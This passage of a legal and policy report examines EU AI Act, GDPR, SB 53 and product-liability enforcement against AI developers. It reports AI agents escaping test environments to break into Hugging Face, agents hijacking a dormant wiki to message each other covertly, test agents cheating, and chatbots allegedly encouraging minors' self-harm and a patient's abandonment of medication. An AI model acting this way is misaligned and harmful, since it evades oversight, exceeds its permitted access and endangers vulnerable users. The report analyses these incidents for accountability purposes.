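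The Act therefore probably covered GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, but whether it covered the research model is doubtful unless that model was closely related to a released one. This gap is serious because a model can be most dangerous before release. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A broad exemption would exclude the versions that companies test with the fewest restrictions and leave the Act covering the safer ones.

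### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as complaining that Europe's response had been "silence". But both companies had briefed officials before going public, and on 31 July an official told Reuters that the Commission might follow up more formally.

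The Commission first used its new powers later that month. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that it had asked selected developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among more than 30 recipients, but the Commission did not publish a list.

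The inquiry into the break-ins became public in October. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October and also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews had already asked whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

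The Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected organisations in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. The companies could not safely ignore the requests, even if they believed the exemption protected them. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web in August that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

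On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could lead to the first authoritative decision on the exemption, which a company could challenge in the EU courts. Opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

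Judging by its questions, the Commission seems more interested in whether the companies had prepared adequately than in whether they reported on time. That is sensible, because a case about late reporting would be weak when both companies came forward before the Commission opened an inquiry, and OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to the early signs. However, the break-ins happened before 2 August. The duties already applied then, but a company could dispute whether the Commission may use its new powers to punish earlier conduct.

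### Misconduct that causes no measurable harm

A less dramatic case exposed another weakness in the reporting rules. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and later filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

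The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm. The Code has no obvious deadline for such a case, because its deadlines depend on the type of damage. Under the Code, a "near miss" is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Developers report data on near misses only where the data may be connected with a serious incident that has occurred. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company acted without undue delay. The Next Web also points out that self-reporting does not work if companies fail to notice their own incidents.

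Arnold and Llerena propose instead that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been harmed. Authorities could also demand further details and learn about the most capable models before release. Developers would clearly have to report both the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the wiki. They would also have to report many minor failures, since test agents often try to cheat. The proposal partly addresses this by grouping less urgent events into periodic reports and requiring rapid notice only for the few that need an immediate response.

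If a developer had to report only what its own risk assessments revealed, it could reduce its burden by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore combine reporting with minimum requirements for those assessments. They also want authorities to share what they learn. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so American authorities could learn about an incident from the Commission even if no state law required the developer to report it.

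## Obtaining a fine, an order or compensation under either law

A company with an annual worldwide turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €400 million under the GDPR, up to €300 million under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. Of these laws, only the GDPR entitles an injured person to compensation. Authorities have rarely fined chatbot makers under any of them, and a court has annulled the largest fine so far.

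### Fines and other powers side by side

| | GDPR | AI Act: general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher; half that for some breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| With €10 billion in turnover | €400 million, or €200 million for the lesser breaches | €300 million | $1 million per violation |
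| Who decides | The data protection authority | The European Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Other powers | Orders to correct or erase data, or to restrict or stop processing | Requests, backed by fines, to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in the penalty clause |

Under both EU laws, the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that the percentage is higher. The GDPR's 4% ceiling applies to breaches of its basic principles (such as accuracy), its rules on legal bases, and people's rights. The 2% ceiling covers failures such as a missing impact assessment or weak security. The AI Act sets a separate ceiling of 7% or €35 million for banned practices, which would be €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Offering a tool that makes nude images of people without their consent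 can therefore bring a larger fine than failing to assess systemic risks.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice. If the provider appeals, the CJEU can cancel or reduce the fine, but it can also increase it.

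*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, bases SB 53's penalty on the severity of the violation, not the size of the company, and caps it at $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. At the exchange rate of September 2026, €300 million was about $345 million, so the Attorney General would have to prove roughly 345 violations, each deserving the maximum, to match the AI Act's ceiling. The clause does not specify how to count violations, so if a company ignored its safety framework for a year, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or many.

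For a large developer, an order can be more serious than a fine. A company can pay 4% of a year's turnover and keep operating, but it may lose a product if an authority orders it to erase or withdraw a model.

### Who can complain and who can sue

Anyone who believes that a company has processed their data unlawfully can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, including the one where they live or work. If the authority doesn't deal with the complaint properly, the person can take the authority to court, and either the person or the company can appeal against a binding decision, as Bird & Bird's *Remedies and liabilities* explains. A non-profit organisation can act for the person, as noyb does for Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

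People can also sue the company directly in the country where they live, without first complaining to a regulator. Holmen's complaint has been pending in Dublin since 2025, but the rules that sent it there apply only to regulators, so he could still ask a Norwegian court to order OpenAI to correct what ChatGPT says about him. He would have to pay a lawyer, however, and might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs if he lost.

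### What Article 82 requires for compensation

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage from a breach of the regulation to compensation from the controller or processor. Material damage is financial, such as losing a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false claim. Non-material damage includes distress. A company avoids liability if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

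The CJEU explained these conditions in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal company had used statistics to infer people's political leanings. One man, upset to learn that it had linked him to a party, claimed €1,000, although the company had not passed the inference on. The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself give a right to compensation. The claimant must also show that he suffered damage and that the breach caused it, but national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. National courts decide the amount under their own rules. In later judgments, the CJEU added that the purpose of compensation is to make good the victim's damage, not to punish the company.

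Holmen would have to show that OpenAI breached the accuracy principle, which depends on whether it took every reasonable step. His fear that someone will believe the story could count, because the CJEU has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage. He would probably receive a modest sum unless he could prove that the story had caused him a specific loss.

If a company trained a model on people's private messages, those people would find it easier to prove a breach than to prove damage, since the model may never repeat anything they wrote. Germany's Federal Court of Justice helped such claimants in November 2024 when it ruled, in a case about leaked Facebook data, that losing control of one's data is damage in itself. It suggested about €100 as compensation. Few people would sue for €100 on their own, but at that rate a group action for a million users would be worth about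 €100 million.

Causation is the main difficulty for the teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. Her parents would have to show that a breach of data protection law, such as missing safeguards for children's data, caused the injury, and the company would reply that the chatbot's words caused it, not the company's handling of her data. Hugging Face's customers could claim compensation if the agents had reached their personal data and they suffered damage as a result, but only from a company that had breached the GDPR, for instance through poor security.

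### Italy's block on ChatGPT and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made the chatbot unavailable there. The order led OpenAI to add information about its use of data, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check before it restored the service about four weeks later.

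The Garante took much longer to impose the fine. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run an information campaign in the Italian media. According to Diritto.it, the Garante found that OpenAI had not properly shown a legal basis for training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy and no suitable age checks, and had failed to report a March 2023 data breach. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

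Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, if a company processes data in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles any remaining dispute. The company therefore deals mainly with one regulator, and a complaint made in France can lead to a decision by the Dutch or Irish authority.

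The Garante opened its proceedings in January 2024, when it still had the power to do so. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its establishment in the EU. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies whose establishment changes during a case. It held that an authority must hand over the file if it has not made a final decision when the change happens. The court also found that neither exception applied, because the case did not concern Italy alone and was not urgent enough for provisional measures.

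The Rome court left open all the Garante's findings, including the one on the data breach. It did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully, so the annulment does not give OpenAI or any other developer a precedent on training data.

The ruling follows the EDPB's opinion and spares companies from parallel cases over the same conduct. But it allows a company to change its regulator during an investigation by opening a qualifying office. The new authority then has to take over a case about conduct it has not investigated. The two noyb complaints about false output show how long people can wait once a case has moved to Ireland.

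### Chatbot makers without an office in the EU

A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the one-stop shop, so any national authority whose residents it serves can act against it. Italy's authority has done so repeatedly. In February 2023 it blocked Replika, a chatbot that poses as a friend or partner, and in 2025 it fined the American developer, Luka, €5 million over its legal basis for processing data and its lack of age checks. In January 2025 it ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after they claimed that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them.

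The third case concerned Character.AI, an American service on which users chat with invented characters. The Garante applied the GDPR because the service was available to people in Italy and in Italian. On 3 July 2026 it found five breaches, which Mondaq describes in detail:

- The privacy notice was vague, and for more than a year it existed only in English.
- The company had not told people, including those who never used the service, that it had trained its models on their data.
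- Its safeguards for children did not work. In a test, a user who gave an age of 15 could still register, and minors' profiles were public by default.
- It wrote its first impact assessment in November 2024, more than two years after launching the service.
- It appointed a representative in the EU only in May 2025.

The Garante fined Character.AI €158,000, less than 1% of the €20 million that the GDPR allows even for a company with no turnover. The accompanying order is more demanding. Character.AI must make minors' profiles private by default, repair its age checks, and either make its handling of the training data lawful or delete the data. It must also report to the Garante within 120 days.

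This decision is the closest to the teenager's case. The Garante could act on the safeguards for children without proof that a child had been harmed. But none of the five breaches concerned what the characters said to children. A chatbot with functioning age checks and private profiles could still encourage an adult, or a child who lied about her age, to self-harm.

### A Belgian order and an Irish inquiry

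Belgium's authority has gone further than the Rome court on whether training is lawful. It ruled on a complaint about an unnamed app that lets people create their own chatbots and trains its models on their conversations. According to the Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, published on 17 November 2026, the company could rely on legitimate interest for ordinary conversations because chatbot users can reasonably expect this kind of training and the company had taken precautions. For special category data, it needed explicit consent, which it had not obtained.

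The authority issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to comply. If it misses that deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two breaches, or about €730,000 over a year. The parties had 30 days to appeal. The ruling gives developers usable guidance on ordinary chats, but a company that cannot reliably filter out passing mentions of an illness would have to ask every user for explicit consent or stop training on conversations.

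Ireland may produce the first decision on a major developer. In April 2025 its Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts by people in Europe to train Grok. The inquiry covers whether the training was lawful and compatible with the purpose for which X had collected the posts, and whether X had informed people properly. The inquiry was still open when the regulator published its annual report in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. It is separate from the later inquiry into Grok's sexual images. In October, Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) counted two large technology companies under Irish inquiry over their AI models.

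### Large fines for older practices

European regulators have imposed very large fines, but so far for technologies other than large language models. In October 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824.99 million on Uber, whose software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and went to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber has appealed. According to StartupCafe's *Uber a primit o amendă GDPR de 825 milioane EUR*, it calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

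A month earlier, the Data Protection Commission (2026) had fined Google €403 million over its handling of users' location data and given it six months to comply. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated" (Associated Press, *Google hit with $463 million fine for EU location data rule breach*, 2026). The Google inquiry opened in February 2020 and covered conduct from 2018 to 2020. If the inquiry into Grok's training data took as long, it would end in late 2031, by which time X would probably have replaced the models concerned several times.

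A fine imposed long after the conduct can still be large, because authorities calculate the maximum from recent turnover. The Dutch authority used Uber's 2025 turnover, although the conduct had ended by 2022. An AI company that grows quickly could therefore face a much higher maximum fine at the time of the decision than when it trained the model.

Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in GDPR fines by the end of 2025, but the state had reportedly received only about €20 million, or 0.5%, because companies were challenging the decisions, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*. None of the money from these fines goes to the people whose data the companies misused. Uber's drivers will also get nothing from the Dutch fine, so a Swiss organisation, PersonalData.io, is preparing a group claim for compensation.

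### Ireland's supervision without fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission does most of its work on language models without fines or formal decisions. Companies show it a product before launch, and it asks questions, makes recommendations and continues to monitor the product afterwards. Taking part is generally voluntary, and the recommendations are not binding. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes five years of this work.

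Between 2021 and 2025 the regulator examined about 180 AI products and services, 143 of which involved generative AI, according to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026). Of the products launched in 2024 and 2025, 59% received recommendations, usually about three, though one received 18. The regulator most often wanted companies to explain more clearly what they did with people's data. Companies delayed or cancelled nine launches after it intervened, and 95% of the products went ahead without the regulator delaying them.

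The case studies in Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describe how Meta revised its plan, announced in May 2024, to train its model on users' data. The regulator found that people struggled to understand the notices and complete the objection form, and it doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta paused the training at the regulator's request and returned in February 2025 with new assessments, more filtering and clearer notices. The Cologne court later allowed the revised plan.

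In another case, the regulator found that people using a chatbot on their phones without a subscription could not opt out of training. The fault may have affected 7.7 million users. The company fixed it within about a month and promised not to train on the data it had collected in the meantime. A third company wanted to use every public post since its platform began. The regulator advised it to leave out posts from before 2014, because people could not have expected this use when they wrote them, and the company agreed.

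These results support the argument that supervision works better than penalties for training data. A request to pause can keep someone's posts out of a model, but a fine in 2031 cannot remove them from a model trained in 2025. Supervision also addresses small defects that nobody would complain about, such as a missing option on a phone. The regulator also used supervision to obtain the promises about private messages that it announced on 4 December 2026.

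This process has serious drawbacks, though. The regulator never certifies that a product complies with the GDPR, and it does not publish its reasoning in each case. The public knows that 7.7 million people could not opt out, but Legal 500's account does not name the chatbot, so people cannot tell whether they were affected. The launch figures are also hard to interpret, because 95% of products going ahead on time could mean either that companies had fixed the problems early or that the regulator asked for little. The Cologne court also gave legal weight to a process that outsiders could not examine when it treated the regulator's decision not to intervene as a point in Meta's favour.

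The campaign group Ekō accuses the regulator of using "amicable resolution" to bury a complaint about Meta instead of issuing a formal decision that the complainants could have challenged. Max Schrems has called it "mind-blowing" that one of the three commissioners, Niamh Sweeney, used to lobby for Meta (IAPP, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, 2026). Ekō's criticism is the stronger one, because Sweeney's previous job is a reason for scrutiny but does not show that the regulator is lenient. She was also one of the commissioners who fined Google €403 million.

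Supervision also depends on the regulator's power to seek a court order, because a company could otherwise ignore its advice. In August 2024 X refused to stop using personal data to train Grok, and the regulator applied to Ireland's High Court for an order against it. X then undertook to stop and to delete the datasets. Supervision is therefore a good way to change future training if the regulator is willing to go to court, but it does not help someone like Holmen, who needs a decision on a harm that has already occurred.

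According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the regulator has noticed people using data protection law as a substitute for social norms where it may not be the best fit. It gives sexual images made without consent as an example.

### No penalty yet under a safety law

By early December 2026, no developer had received a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or a civil penalty under SB 53. The European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and it had not opened formal proceedings in its inquiry into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

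SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation could have led to the law's first test, but the group could not take the matter to court itself. A violation could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

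In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as high. He may have relied on the other laws because letting agents break into another company's systems is not in itself a violation of SB 53, whose penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish a document, report an incident, tell the truth about its risks or follow its own framework.

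## Suing under liability and consumer protection law

If a chatbot has encouraged a teenager to harm himself, his parents have no claim under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which concern far larger harms. The GDPR helps only if a breach of data protection law, not just the chatbot's words, caused the injury. If he has died, the GDPR no longer protects his data, because it covers only living people.

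Families have therefore turned to older law. In the United States they sue for negligence and defective products, often adding a consumer protection claim. Eleven states have also sued OpenAI since June 2026, mostly under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

### What a family has to prove

In a negligence claim, the family must prove that the developer owed the boy a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused his injury. Product liability is strict, so even a careful developer is liable if the family proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Most families plead both. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical. It includes counts for defective design and failure to warn under each theory, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

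A family can show in several ways that a design is defective, and the Florida Attorney General (2026) uses three of them against OpenAI. The product may be less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and few people expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm unprompted. Its dangers may outweigh its benefits, or the developer could have reduced those dangers with a reasonable alternative design.

The last of these is easier to prove if the company already uses the safer design for something else. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave. The Model Spec treated refusing to reproduce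 copyrighted text as a firm rule that users cannot override, but gave less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit their daughter needed. The difference is good evidence of the company's priorities but weaker evidence that the limit would have worked, because a model has to tell dangerous medical advice from useful advice and may not follow the rule it is given.

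### Whether a chatbot is a product and its words are speech

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

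American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their claim, holding that product liability does not extend to the content of a book. If courts treat a chatbot's answers like the content of the mushroom guide, they could reject a family's strict liability claim before trial.

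In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway avoided that result in May 2025 by separating the app from the ideas it expressed. She accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. According to Futurism, she wrote that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was not prepared to give such words constitutional protection at that stage of the case.

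Her distinction works well for age checks but less well for the main complaint, since much of the alleged harm came from what the chatbot wrote. Garcia's side can reply that although nobody at the company chose those words, the company made design decisions when it chose how to train the model and what to optimise it for. That is a good answer, but courts would still have to decide how much of a conversation they can attribute to the design.

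Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia alleged that Google had given Character.AI access to its cloud infrastructure and had been closely involved in its language model. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A company that supplies or helps build a model may therefore have to defend a claim over another company's product.

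The ruling only allowed Garcia's case to continue, and no jury heard it. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle her claim and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. The speech defence remains in dispute. In a federal case described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is contesting it.

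### Misuse and causation in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, aged 16. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT was defective, that it had given their son instructions for suicide, and that the company had failed to warn parents of known dangers.

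OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and that he had misused it, because the company's terms of service prohibit asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also cited his chat logs, claiming he had told the chatbot that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

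The misuse defence looks weak. Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and a company whose terms forbid conversations about suicide has plainly foreseen them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, argues that Raine used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

Causation is harder for the family. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though they recognise exceptions. In California, the parents have to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death, but not that it was the only cause. A jury would still have to decide how much difference the chatbot made to a boy who had been at risk for years.

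That defence would be much weaker against the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. They say he had no history of mental illness, and that over three months ChatGPT led him from questions about Stoicism to the idea that death was freedom. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) also reports their claim that police investigators named these conversations as a contributing factor. Twenty-three days before he died, he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and his parents allege that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. They sued in San Francisco, so families outside the United States can at least try to use Californian law.

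The Habib case is one of three suits announced together in October 2026. Their claims include invasion of privacy as well as negligence and product liability, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

By early December 2026 no ruling on OpenAI's liability in *Raine* had been reported, and press coverage gave no trial date. About a dozen other suits against the company are proceeding together in a California state court. They include one for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April a federal judge allowed a separate suit for Soelberg's estate to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the two suits did not duplicate each other, so his ruling is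 little indication of whether either will succeed.

### What the states allege

In a consumer protection case, states can argue that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was. They can win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

| Filed in 2026 | State | Main legal claims | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Damages, court orders, up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
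| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, in separate suits | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Damages, penalties, changes to ChatGPT |
| 16 November | California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court orders, surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

Texas sued in late October under its consumer protection act, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

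None of the ten counts in Florida's complaint relies on an AI safety statute, but one relies on a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires online services to notify parents and obtain their consent before collecting data from children under 13. Florida brings this count under its own consumer protection act, arguing that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the count arises under federal law. Florida asked to have the case sent back, and seven weeks later the federal judge had not ruled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A state that relies on a federal privacy law in this way may spend months arguing about which court should hear the case.

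The eight October suits also focus on consumer protection and nuisance, according to the Reuters account in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* says Nebraska also sues under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which covers how online services treat children. Some of the states want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

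Kentucky relied more directly on data protection law when it sued Character.AI in January 2026. Its claims include a violation of the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which had been in force for a week, according to Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* (2026).

California is suing OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He argues that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, and that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful"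 practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could use it to sue over a breach of another statute.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In response to the eight states, it pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and asked for industry-wide policies, as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The fact that other labs have the same problem may help OpenAI show that its testing was reasonable, but it does not address the allegation that the company misled people about its own safety.

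Each penalty is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but courts can multiply it by the number of violations. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. The court later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the public nuisance. The same number of violations would cost $750 million at Florida's maximum rate and $187.5 million for each defendant at California's rate. But penalties normally go to the state, so Raine's parents would still need to win their own case.

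Some states are also using these old laws to seek controls that no safety statute imposes. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. SB 53 requires no approval, and the AI Act does not require a licence to train a model. A judge would have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, and an order would bind only OpenAI, whereas a legislature could set a standard for every developer.

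### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers AI systems, including those people use over the internet, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so the new rules will not help a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot in 2025. But a substantially modified product can count as new, and developers often release new models.

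The directive imposes strict liability for death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to private property and loss of private data. A developer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service, though a court can reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

Proving a defect would ordinarily be the hardest part, because the developer has the test results. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, where claimants already have extensive rights to obtain documents. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

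- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. A developer would struggle to make this argument about self-harm after *Garcia* and *Raine*.

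The directive leaves a version of the mushroom problem unsolved. Under its recitals, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the CJEU rejected a claim by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that incorrect advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's answers to that column. But the newspaper printed the same text for everyone, whereas a chatbot adapts its answers to a particular user, sometimes over months. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning and the needs of the people it is intended for. These provisions suggest that courts should examine how a developer designed the chatbot to treat a distressed teenager, but the CJEU has not yet decided this.

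The directive will help few of the other people and companies harmed by language models. Only natural persons can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not sue under it after a break-in. An invasion of privacy does not count as damage by itself, which rules out most people whose private messages a company used for training. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, would need to show that the story had made him medically ill.

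### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

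The withdrawal matters less to a teenager's family, because the Product Liability Directive already covers injury and death without proof of fault. It matters more to a company whose servers AI agents have entered, or to someone who has lost money but was not injured. They have to rely on national liability law and prove what the developer did wrong inside a system they cannot examine. Because national laws differ, a developer also has to prepare for up to 27 sets of rules across the member states.

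### Using a breach of the GDPR or a safety law as evidence

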